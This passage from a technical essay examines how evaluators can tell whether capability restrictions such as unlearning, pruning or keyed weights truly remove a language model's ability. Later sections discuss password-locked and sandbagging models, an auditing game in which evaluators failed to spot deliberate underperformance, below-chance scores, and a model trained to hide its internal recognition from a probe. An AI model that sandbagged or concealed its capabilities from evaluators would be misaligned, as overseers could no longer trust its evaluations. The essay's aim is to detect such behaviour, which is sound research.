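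In a proposed sequential version of the test, the evaluator updates the evidence as results come in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing several capabilities at once needs a stricter standard, because each test is another chance to declare a capability absent by mistake. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, so an evaluator checking five capabilities would need 459 failures in a row for each.

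These calculations assume that the test could have detected the capability. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a model known to have the capability, tested in the same way. For a capability restriction, the obvious choice is the unrestricted model. If that model solves only 2% of the programming problems, a restricted model with the same ability would fail 50 problems in a row about 36% of the time, so the 50 failures would be weak evidence that the restriction had any effect.

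The 95% is a convention, and Kaur shows how to replace it with a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose a regulator considers a success rate of 1% unacceptable and 0.5% acceptable, and initially thinks the two equally likely. If wrongly approving the model would be a hundred times worse than needlessly delaying it, the regulator should ask for 915 trials without a success.

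Token accuracy needs a different test, because even a model without the capability gets many tokens right. The evaluator has to show that the accuracy is below $\delta_t$ by more than the margin of error. That margin is easy to underestimate, because tokens from one document are not independent: a model that knows a particular software library will do well throughout a file that uses it. The usual correction divides the number of tokens by the design effect

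$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in each document and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a document.

Suppose that a test has 100,000 tokens, the true accuracy is near 25% and $\rho$ is 0.05. If the tokens come from 200 files of 500 tokens each, they carry as much information as about 3,900 independent tokens. The model must then score below about 23.8% to establish with 95% confidence that its true accuracy is below 25%. If the tokens come from 20 files of 5,000 each, they carry as much information as only about 400 independent tokens, and the score must be below about 21.4%. OPT-6.7b scored 25.00% on code with one set of permissions and 24.76% with another. A test with errors of this size could not establish that the true accuracy was below a 25% threshold in either case.

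The correlation of 0.05 is assumed, but measured effects can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule, and models tend to get most of a rule's questions right or most of them wrong. Accounting for this clustering widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) measured the effect on setting cut-offs, using 14,041 sentences from a dataset for recognizing names. Drawing whole documents instead of separate sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the cut-off.

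An evaluator can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling. They draw whole documents at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, then recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this approach for questions that share a passage.

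For permitted tasks, the evaluator has to show that the damage is small, not just fail to find any. Rauba and colleagues reduced the computation available in individual blocks of a small Qwen model and plotted the effect on school subjects such as biology and physics, graying out changes that were not statistically significant. This is a sensible way to find the blocks that matter for chemistry, but a grayed-out fall in physics could still be real, especially if the physics test was short. The condition on $\gamma_t$ is met only if the largest fall consistent with the data is below the tolerance.

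More tokens or more trials reduce sampling error only for the kind of text in the test. A low score on 10,000 GitHub files is weak evidence about database queries if none of the files contains one. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. They find that for a family spanning several environments, the number of tests required depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. A developer who wants to restrict "programming" would therefore need to sample many languages and kinds of program, and set a separate threshold for any with a different floor.

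## Whether a lower token score means the task can no longer be done

A token accuracy test measures how well a model predicts the tokens of programs somebody else wrote, but in a programming task the model has to write its own. Most tasks have many correct solutions, so a model can miss many tokens in the test and still write programs that work. It can also fail at the task despite predicting most tokens correctly, because a single wrong token can stop a program from working.

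### Twenty tokens at 82%

Before any restriction, Gemma-2-27b correctly predicted 82% of the tokens in a set of GitHub files. Suppose that it has an 82% chance on each token of a 20-token function, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it reproduces the whole function is then

$$0.82^{20} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. For the restricted version that scored 50.8%, the same calculation gives roughly one chance in a million.

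Neither figure estimates how often the model can write a working function. A function that adds two numbers works whether it is named `add` or `sum_two`, and with or without an opening comment. In the earlier invented example, the probabilities of the eleven scored tokens multiply to about 0.0004, so a model that samples its tokens would write exactly that function about once in 2,300 tries. Nearly all of its other attempts could still add two numbers correctly.

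Success at the task depends on how often the model picks a token that breaks the program, which a token accuracy test does not measure. The test counts `main` in place of `add` and `-` in place of `+` as one miss each, though only the `-` makes the function wrong.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000.

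### How errors build up

Training exposes a model only to text that people wrote, but when the model writes by itself, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put bounds on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when it continues true text. Over $T$ tokens of its own text, its total error $R$ satisfies

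$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower bound applies if mistakes never lead to further mistakes, and the upper bound is the worst case. Perplexity depends only on $\epsilon$, so two models with the same perplexity can differ in how much their errors build up. Arora and colleagues measured this buildup in a small GPT-2 model that continued Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. Its total error was about 61% above the lower bound when it always chose the most likely token, and 39% above when it sampled. Errors therefore built up, but far less than in the worst case, which at that length would be hundreds of times the lower bound.

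In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, new mistakes became more likely, except in models that reasoned at length before answering. For models that answer directly, then, assuming that errors are independent can be too optimistic.

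It can also be too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while local patterns largely settle the rest. They replace the single error rate with two:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$, and the others have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$. The formula combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all its parts on one benchmark. But it shows how a restriction can do damage that is hard to see in an average. Suppose a 100-token program has nine key tokens and the model never errs on the others. If the restriction raises $e_{\text{key}}$ from 1% to 20%, the average error rate per token rises by only 1.7 percentage points, while the chance of a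 correct program falls from 91% to 13%.

Real tasks usually tolerate some errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats an output as acceptable if its total error stays within a budget, so each early error leaves less room for later ones. In a program, a misspelled word in a comment would use none of the budget, while a missing bracket could use all of it.

Success also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in nine languages. When the model always chose its most likely token, pruning lowered its accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When it sampled ten answers, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. For someone who can easily check answers, such as a programmer who can run the code, the ten-answer measure is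 closer to what the model can do for them.

### Smooth changes that look sudden

The arithmetic of long answers has a history in a debate about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and large ones had, with a sharp jump between them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ tokens, then an all-or-nothing score is approximately

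$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

As $p$ rises smoothly, $p^L$ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the curves they got by assuming independence looked like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability could come from the choice of scoring method. It used GPT-3 models and sums of two four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing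 measures, which checked either whether the answer matched the correct one exactly or whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

A capability restriction runs the process in reverse. In this table, $p$ is the chance that each token is acceptable, and the other columns give the chance that a whole program is correct if errors are independent:

| Chance per token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
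|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

A restriction that lowers the chance that each token is correct from 99% to 95% would eliminate nearly all correct 100-token programs but leave most five-token ones. An evaluator who tests only long programs could therefore conclude that a model can no longer program when it can still write useful one-line commands.

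*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the claim that the jumps are an illusion. It argues that the perplexity of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice question, because it doesn't reflect whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that abilities appear once the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, which remains even with continuous measures. The dispute matters most to people who want to predict what larger models will do. If a restriction sharply reduces how many of a model's programs work, the loss is real to the user even if it came from a smooth change in token probabilities.

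Compounding errors do not explain every failure either. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed single layers from models such as Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 200 simple problems like (7 + 5) − 6. It scored only the first token of the answer, so no earlier mistake could have affected the result. Accuracy still dropped substantially when the removed layer was near the middle. The token score was a very good measure of the skill here because each problem had one right answer, which the model either ranked first or did not.

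### The Perl experiments

Proud and Fram applied unlearning methods to Qwen3-8B to remove its ability to program in Perl, and compared its token probabilities with whether its programs worked. At intervals during the unlearning, the model wrote four programs for each of 33 problems, and they ran all 132 against tests.

The original model solved 93.9% of the problems. One run applied RMU, the method that scrambles internal activity, to all 36 of the model's layers. Performance declined slowly at first. Then, between training steps 367 and 373, the share of programs that passed fell from 45.5% to 11.4%, which raised the loss relative to the original model from 52% to 88%.

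Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large, even if the four programs for each problem carried no more information than one. But this was a single run, and other runs may not fall at the same place or as steeply.

In 20 further runs, Proud and Fram also tracked the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of correct Perl answers. For two of the methods they used a threshold of 0.249 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm), which they had borrowed from earlier runs that edited fewer layers. If this means a fall of 0.249 from the original model's value, as it appears to, the typical probability of a correct token was about 22% lower at the threshold. The runs had lost very different amounts of working Perl when they crossed it:

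| Method | Runs | Threshold in nats | Share of original performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4 | 0.249 | 8% to 15% |
| RMU, all layers | 8 | 0.229 | Rose by 13 to 45 points between neighboring checkpoints |
| RepNoise | 8 | 0.249 | Jumped in one step from 55–64% to 76–93% |

NPO lowers the probability of the target answers relative to a reference copy of the model. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on the target material toward random noise. All eight RepNoise runs crossed the threshold at step 27 or 28. The RMU runs crossed theirs between steps 235 and 333. Their checkpoints were 11 to 15 steps apart, too far apart to tell whether performance on Perl had collapsed in one step.

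An evaluator who had seen only the RepNoise runs might reasonably treat 0.249 nats as the point where Perl is disabled. If they applied the same threshold to NPO, they would call Perl disabled in a model that still solved 85% to 92% as many problems as the original. A stricter threshold that suited NPO could be much too strict for RepNoise, whose later checkpoints solved 20 to 25 percentage points fewer problems in Bash, at least twice the 10-point limit.

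The formula $p^L$ explains how a gradual decline in average token probability can lead to a sudden drop in the share of working programs, but it doesn't explain why the methods differ. If that share depended only on the average token probability, NPO and RepNoise would have had similar losses at the same threshold. They did not, so the pattern of the damage must matter too.

One plausible reason is that NPO trains on almost the same quantity that the threshold measures. It can make the reference answers less probable without stopping the model from writing other correct programs. RepNoise, by contrast, disturbs the internal activity that the model would need to write any Perl program.

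The results are limited because Proud and Fram had used the same 33 problems to choose the edits, and they settled on the rule for counting the RepNoise jumps after seeing initial results. Differences in thresholds and numerical precision also prevent a fair comparison of how much computation each method needs. These limits could not plausibly explain the difference between a loss of 15% and one of 76%.

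Numerical precision alone can change the token score. In early runs with two other unlearning methods, Proud and Fram measured Perl probabilities in the 32-bit model during training and in the saved 16-bit copy. The probabilities fell 2.3 to 7.2 times less in the saved copy, partly because rounding erases very small changes to the weights. A model could therefore pass the threshold during training but fail it in the form that users download, so evaluators should score the released file.

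The sharp drop also made it hard to stop training at the right time. Proud and Fram aimed to cut Perl performance by at least half without too much damage elsewhere. Single-layer edits achieved this in all five runs, but only when they chose the stopping point afterward from saved checkpoints, and retraining soon restored the Perl ability. Edits to more layers succeeded in at most two of five runs. When Proud and Fram tried to choose the stopping point for all-layer edits during training, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before Perl performance had dropped enough. They then added Bash to the material the model should keep, but the same thing happened in all five new runs.

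### Wrong programs and missing programs

A program with one faulty line and an empty reply both count as failures in a pass rate. In the Perl experiments, the failed programs remained recognizable Perl as the single-layer edit took effect. With edits to three widely spaced layers or to all 36, the model went straight to output that was cut short or empty.

A recognizable program that fails its tests is evidence of partial ability. A person who knows some Perl might repair it, or the model might succeed on an easier problem. The kind of failure also varies. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one particular layer from a Qwen model, unbalanced parentheses became much more common in its code. They counted these errors separately from undefined variables and other invalid syntax.

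An empty reply may mean that the model has lost Perl completely, or that it has become likely to end its reply too early. If the token that marks the end of a reply becomes the top prediction after the first line, the user gets no program, but a token accuracy test would record one miss and continue from the reference text. An evaluator could block that token and see whether working code follows. Formatting errors can also make a capability look lost. Removing some layers from a Mistral model led it to mangle the markers around its code, and Shrestha and colleagues note that this can disrupt the software that extracts and runs the program.

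*CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in models that AI agents had compressed to save memory. When the uncompressed models failed a programming problem, their code usually ran but did not pass the tests. Some heavily pruned models instead produced repetitive or truncated code.

Their results also support the lesson about thresholds, in a setting where nobody was trying to remove anything. They measured perplexity on text that the original model had written, and accuracy on 150 questions in math, programming and trivia. These are three versions of Qwen3.8 27B:

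| Version | Perplexity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3.22 | 74% |
| Compressed to 12 GiB by GPTQ, a standard method | 3.55 | 46% |
| Compressed to 8 GiB by an AI agent | 4.28 | 61% |

Loss rose about three times as much in the agent's version as in the GPTQ version, but the agent's version answered more questions correctly. In another run, an agent's successive versions improved in perplexity and on the programming and trivia questions, while math accuracy fell from 88% to 72% (from 44 to 36 correct answers out of 50). Chance may account for part of that fall.

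Token scores and task results can also agree. *PreUnlearn* (2026) used a single unlearning method on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the side effects on three groups of Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points, and the three groups ranked in the same order when the damage was measured by perplexity. The paper warns against generalizing from one model and one method. Still, its results suggest that an evaluator could reasonably run full programs at a few checkpoints, see how the token score relates to their results for that method, and use the token score in between because it takes less compute.

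### Matching the measure to the capability

Some capabilities involve no task separate from what the token score measures. Tiered Language Models, the scheme in which a secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights, illustrate this well because El Feghali and colleagues tested three capabilities and chose a different measure for each. They trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web text, then taught each capability to the version with the key (the keyed version) while trying to leave the public version unchanged.

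| Capability | Measure | With the key | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Loss on Spanish text | Fell steadily | No improvement |
| Facts about 400 invented people | Exact recall | 100% | 0% |
| Following instructions | Win rate according to a judge model | Above 85% | About 15% |

In the Spanish experiment, the capability was predicting Spanish text, so loss measured it directly. El Feghali and colleagues compare loss only between versions with the same tokenizer and test data, and do not treat it as a general measure of usefulness. They also point out that small differences can matter. On English text, the loss of their two model sizes differed by only 0.34, although the larger model was much more capable.

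A lower loss on Spanish still doesn't guarantee that the model can do any particular task in Spanish. When El Feghali and colleagues prompted the larger model with the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the public version produced repeated fragments. The keyed version wrote that the capital was one of the cities in the province of Madrid. This is good Spanish and not exactly false, but it would be a poor answer to a geography question.

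For the invented people, exact recall is the right measure because each question has only one correct answer. Each person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model received three of these and had to supply the fourth. El Feghali and colleagues also define a partial score, the share of the answer's tokens that the model gets right. If someone earns $83,472, an answer of $83,915 could get partial credit, depending on how the tokenizer splits the number, even though the model would not have recalled the salary. The researchers avoided round salaries so that a model could not match one exactly by guessing a common figure.

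Neither measure would suit instructions, because a request such as one to describe the end of a championship game has many good answers. El Feghali and colleagues therefore used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions where a judge model picks the better of two replies to each. In one example, the public version kept repeating that the pass was a touchdown pass, while the keyed version described a complete play.

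The keyed version's win rate rose from near 50% to above 85%, while the public version's dropped to about 15%. The final win rates add up to roughly 100%, as one would expect if the judge compared the two versions with each other. In that case, the public version's drop reflects the keyed version's improvement and does not mean that the public version got worse at following instructions. The public version's loss on the instruction data, which does not depend on an opponent, stayed essentially flat.

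## Low scores from models that still have the answer

A model that still has the capability can also score below the threshold. The evaluator may have asked the questions in the one form that the restriction blocks, the restriction may have pushed the model toward a particular answer, or somebody may have trained the model to do badly by default.

### One fact in several forms

Most of the evidence on question forms comes from facts, because it is easy to ask for the same fact in several ways. Proud and Fram used RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity, to make two Qwen3 models forget geography facts. They then tested each fact in two ways, first by ranking candidate answers by the probability the model gave each one as a completion. After the deepest edits, at layer 27, this ranking was right only 47% to 60% of the time. They also ranked the candidates with yes-or-no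 questions, as in their refusal experiment, and this picked the true answer for every fact in all eight layer-27 runs.

The first form is more like a token accuracy test than the second is, because it also depends on the probability of the answer's tokens. An evaluator who used only that form would have concluded that the models had lost many of the facts. All 24 edits damaged other abilities too much to be usable as a restriction. But that damage doesn't explain the perfect yes-or-no results, because general damage should have made those worse too.

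Proud and Fram found a similar gap with made-up facts about film directors. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about these facts and added a defense that aims to mislead attackers about which direction in the model's internal activity produces refusals. They then attacked the five models that had passed their initial checks by editing the weights to remove refusals, which cut the refusal rate from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. When asked to name the director, the attacked models answered 0% to 46% of 416 questions correctly, compared with 57% to 61% for models with refusal training but no added defense. Yet the defended models ranked the correct director first among four candidates 94% to 99% of the time.

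The size of this gap is uncertain. Proud and Fram used different questions for the two measures, and they kept only attacks that left ranking accuracy at 90% or more, so the high accuracy partly reflects that selection. The attack was also meant to remove refusals, and one meant to recover the facts might have produced more correct written answers. Still, a model without the facts would rank the true director first only about a quarter of the time.

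*TULIP* (2026) suggests how a model can fail on an answer's tokens and still give the answer. It compares several unlearning methods and finds that three, including NPO, sometimes change only the format of an answer. These methods suppress the tokens of the original answer, but if the model starts its reply with a different token, the rest of the reply can still give the same information. For example, a model might no longer complete "She was born in" correctly but still write "Her birthplace is Lima". A token accuracy test on the original sentence would miss this, because it always supplies the original wording.

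*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests each unlearned subject with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice, and questions that make the model break a name into different tokens. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds questions that take several steps of reasoning and reports that these often recover an unlearned fact more easily than direct questions do.

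No question form is reliably the most revealing. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that, after unlearning, models make more errors on true-or-false questions than on multiple choice, which seems to contradict the geography results. One possible reason is that Proud and Fram only compared candidates with each other. A model that had become inclined to answer "No" to everything would fail many true-or-false questions, but it could still favor "Yes" slightly more for Ottawa than for Toronto. The same paper reports much lower error rates on questions that reworded the same claims and had not been used in the unlearning.

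The scoring rule can change the result even when the question stays the same. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D or to the full text of each answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that this choice can determine whether an unlearned model appears to have regained its knowledge under attack.

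Multiple choice can also hide differences between models. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. The models unlearned with NPO and RMU scored 28% and 27% on four-option questions, barely above chance. Fan and colleagues then had the models answer in their own words, and used another model to check whether each reply contained the reference answer. It did in 70% of the original model's replies, 16% of the RMU model's and 2% of the NPO model's. The 2% is weak evidence that NPO erased more, because NPO also damaged the model's writing. In one example, the NPO model's whole answer was a meaningless string repeated several times.

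Sometimes a low score stays low when the form of the questions changes. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning in models that handle both images and text, and compared them with models retrained without the material to be unlearned. It looked for questions that a model got wrong with the options in their original order but right in every variant. In one setting, these made up 13% of the questions for the unlearned models and 26% for the retrained model, and in another, 23% and 17%. The paper found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments. The retrained models' figures are a warning that a change of form can turn wrong answers into right ones even in a model that never learned the material.

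### A bias toward one letter

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, so a small change to the score of one letter can spoil a large share of a model's answers. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, studied this in artificially weakened models. They trained an adapter on Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and varied its strength $\alpha$:

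$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha B A$$

$W$ is one of the model's original weight matrices, and $BA$ is the change that the adapter learned. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, at $\alpha = 1$ the change is applied as trained, and above 1 it is amplified. Raising $\alpha$ lowered accuracy on four-option reasoning questions from about 90% to 24%.

Much of the loss came from a growing bias toward the letter D. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the raw score of D had risen by 1.14 on average, while the scores of A, B and C had fallen by 0.2 to 0.4. The first answers to change were those where the original model's top two choices had been close. Its first choice had led its second by 1.07 on average where the answer changed, compared with 4.99 where it did not.

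At the highest strengths, the model answered D on 97% of the questions the original model got right. Its accuracy settled at 23.7%, the share of questions whose correct answer is D. When Gan and colleagues shuffled the contents of the options for a less extreme version, it still chose D about two thirds of the time. The same training made two Llama models favor A, so the answer key was not the cause.

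To measure how much of the loss this bias explained, they calculated the average change $\bar{\Delta}_c$ in the score of each letter $c$ on half of the questions. On the other half, they subtracted it from the weakened model's scores $z_c$ before picking the highest:

$$z'_c = z_c - \bar{\Delta}_c$$

At $\alpha = 2$, this correction raised accuracy from 52.6% to 73.2% and cut the share of D answers from 70% to 13%. The original model scored 89.4%, so the correction recovered a little over half of the loss. It used the same four numbers for every question, so it could not have supplied any answers. The weakened model still had the knowledge behind the recovered answers. The remaining 16 points could be lost ability or a bias that varies from question to question.

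A similar bias could lower token accuracy on source files. If a restriction raised the score of the line-break token everywhere, the model would predict a line break wherever the correct token had only a small lead, and its top-1 accuracy could fall sharply. Its top-10 accuracy would barely change, because a single token can push the correct one down by only one place. A large gap between the two measures would therefore be a reason to check which wrong tokens the model predicts.

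Some low multiple-choice scores have causes other than a preference for one letter. Fan and colleagues found that in their unlearned models, RMU had mostly changed how the answer letters ranked by score. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similarly low scores, below those of the tokens in the malformed text the model produced.

### How a weakened model differs from a smaller one

If a restriction really makes a model less able, its mistakes should resemble those of a weaker model. Gan and colleagues tested this by comparing their weakened model with Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller model it had learned to imitate. They looked at overall score, accuracy on questions of different difficulty, and the pattern of errors.

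For difficulty they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a test taker $m$ with ability $\theta_m$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $b_i$ is the difficulty of the question and $a_i$ is how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. They estimated these values from the answers of six models, each at two sampling settings. This is a small group, so they used the difficulties only to sort the questions into three levels:

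| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 billion parameters | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Weakened | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Smaller, 1.7 billion parameters | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The weakened and smaller models have nearly the same overall score, but the weakened one answers far more of the hard questions and misses more of the easy ones. A developer who saw only the 75% score could wrongly assume that the restriction had lowered the model to the smaller model's level on hard questions.

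The errors also differed. The weakened model gave its most common letter 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller model. None of the ordinary models in the study exceeded 30%. When Gan and colleagues lowered the weakened model's accuracy to 50%, it gave its most common letter 74% of the time.

People reading the replies would probably not have been able to tell the weakened model from the smaller one. Two annotators sorted 740 replies by type of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread question, without knowing which model had written each reply. On the reasoning questions, the two models made almost the same mix of errors.

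The weakened model's errors looked more natural, closely matching the smaller model's, when it had to write structured calls to software tools, which have no answer letter to favor. Gan and colleagues could confirm this only in the Qwen family, and they trained each version once. Still, the result suggests that a low score on written programs is less likely to come from a simple bias like favoring one letter than a low score on a multiple-choice quiz about code.

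### Models trained to do badly by default

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs about as poor as those of a 1-billion-parameter model.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of requests, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so it can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might work.

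These models simplify the problem. A fixed rule determines when they show the good behavior, and Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained that behavior into them specifically. That training may make it easier to bring out than an ability a model hides for some other reason.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could spot models that underperform on purpose. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless a condition was met. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models, without knowing how many there were. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three honest models more than a 90% chance of underperforming on purpose, and it named Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, as the only model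 fit to deploy.

Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the red team had trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. The training made it match the smaller model's full probability distribution over the next token, as well as its answers. Token accuracy and loss are both computed from that distribution, so they might be no better than a benchmark at exposing such a model.

One of the honest models, Yew, was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. It scored poorly for its apparent size because it was effectively a small model, but the blue team estimated a 95% chance that it was underperforming on purpose. In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models, and it got two of the five right. The results come from one team and a handful of models, so they don't give reliable error rates.

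The rules of the game did not allow the honest models to lose more than five percentage points on any included task. Taylor and colleagues explain that they would not have needed this rule if they could reliably verify that a model had genuinely lost a capability.

### Scores below chance

A score far below chance suggests that a model knows the right answers and avoids them. Gan and colleagues give the exact limit for multiple choice. Let $p_c$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is the letter $c$, and $q_c$ the share of questions on which the model chooses $c$. If the model's choices are unrelated to the correct answers, its expected accuracy is

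$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c \ \ge\ \min_c p_c$$

The sum is a weighted average of the $p_c$, so it cannot be lower than the smallest $p_c$. The smallest $p_c$ equals the usual chance level only when every letter is correct equally often. If D were the correct answer to 5% of the questions, a model with no knowledge of the answers would score 5% by always choosing D.

In their test, the limit was 23.7%. Claude Opus 5 got 3 of 250 questions right when asked to get only 20% right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also got 3 right when asked for 30%. A model that did not know the answers would essentially never score that low. Claude's score of 22.4% at another setting is also below the limit, but only by about three questions, which could easily be luck.

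Smaller models rarely show that they still have the answers by scoring below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* instructed three of them to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction, but one of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored only 2.4% in economics (about 4 out of 167) when told to choose the least likely answer. Guessing would produce a score that low about once in 7,000 tries. The model could therefore recognize enough right answers to avoid them, but a general instruction to do badly did not make it do so.

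The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction, but mostly by favoring letters in the middle of the list. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the test after moving the options to new positions. The model chose E 51% of the time before the move and 50% after. With the moved options, it was right on 72% of the questions where E was correct but only 4% of those where A was. The 4% is below chance because the model preferred other letters. A test whose correct answers were mostly A could therefore make the model appear to avoid correct answers, which is a good reason to randomize the order of the options.

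Cacioli proposes using the spread of the letters as a warning sign. With ten options, the measure is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{c} q_c \log q_c$$

This measure is 1 if the model uses all letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Llama, it fell from 0.97 to 0.68 under the instruction to underperform. The pattern held for the answers as a whole but was weaker for individual questions. The model kept the same letter after the move on only 37% of them, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance for confirming the effect. Only one model showed the effect, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would cause a false alarm.

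Gan and colleagues' weakened models favored certain answer letters without being instructed to underperform. A skewed spread of answer letters is therefore a reason to distrust a low score, but not evidence that the model or its developer intended to hide anything.

### Looking for recognition inside the model

An evaluator with access to the weights can check whether a model recognizes the right answer internally, whatever it writes. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. The model reads a question with its options, and Dingeto records its internal activity $x_j$ at the last token of each option $j$. From a set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto calculates the average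 difference between right and wrong options:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{q,\text{wrong}}\right)$$

For a new question, the option with the largest value of $x_j \cdot w$ counts as the one that the model recognizes. Chance is 25%. In these results, the last column is the rate for questions whose answers the model never knew:

| Model | Right answer recognized | Unknown questions |
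|---|---|---|
| Trained to underperform | 85% | 30% |
| Password-locked | 93% | about 30% |
| Circuit-broken | 90% | about 30% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 39% | 35% |

Circuit breaking and RMU both disrupt the model's internal activity on the restricted material. The right answer was still readable after circuit breaking, but after RMU, recognition fell from 85% to about the level for unknown questions.

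This seems to conflict with Proud and Fram's result, since they recovered every true answer with yes-or-no questions after RMU. The two experiments used different models and facts, and the edits may have changed layers at different depths. Proud and Fram's clearest results came from edits at layer 27, which probably left most of the earlier layers able to recognize a name. RMU also removed recognition less completely in some of Dingeto's tests than in others. In the Zephyr model, recognition of biology answers fell from 91% only as far as 46%.

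Training can also defeat this check. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition as well as its answers, and the signal fell to the level of unknown questions although the model could still do the task. A strong signal is therefore good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a weak one is much less informative if the developer might have trained against the check. The method also needs a list of candidate answers, so it suits facts better than open-ended skills such as programming.

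## Testing whether the capability returns after retraining

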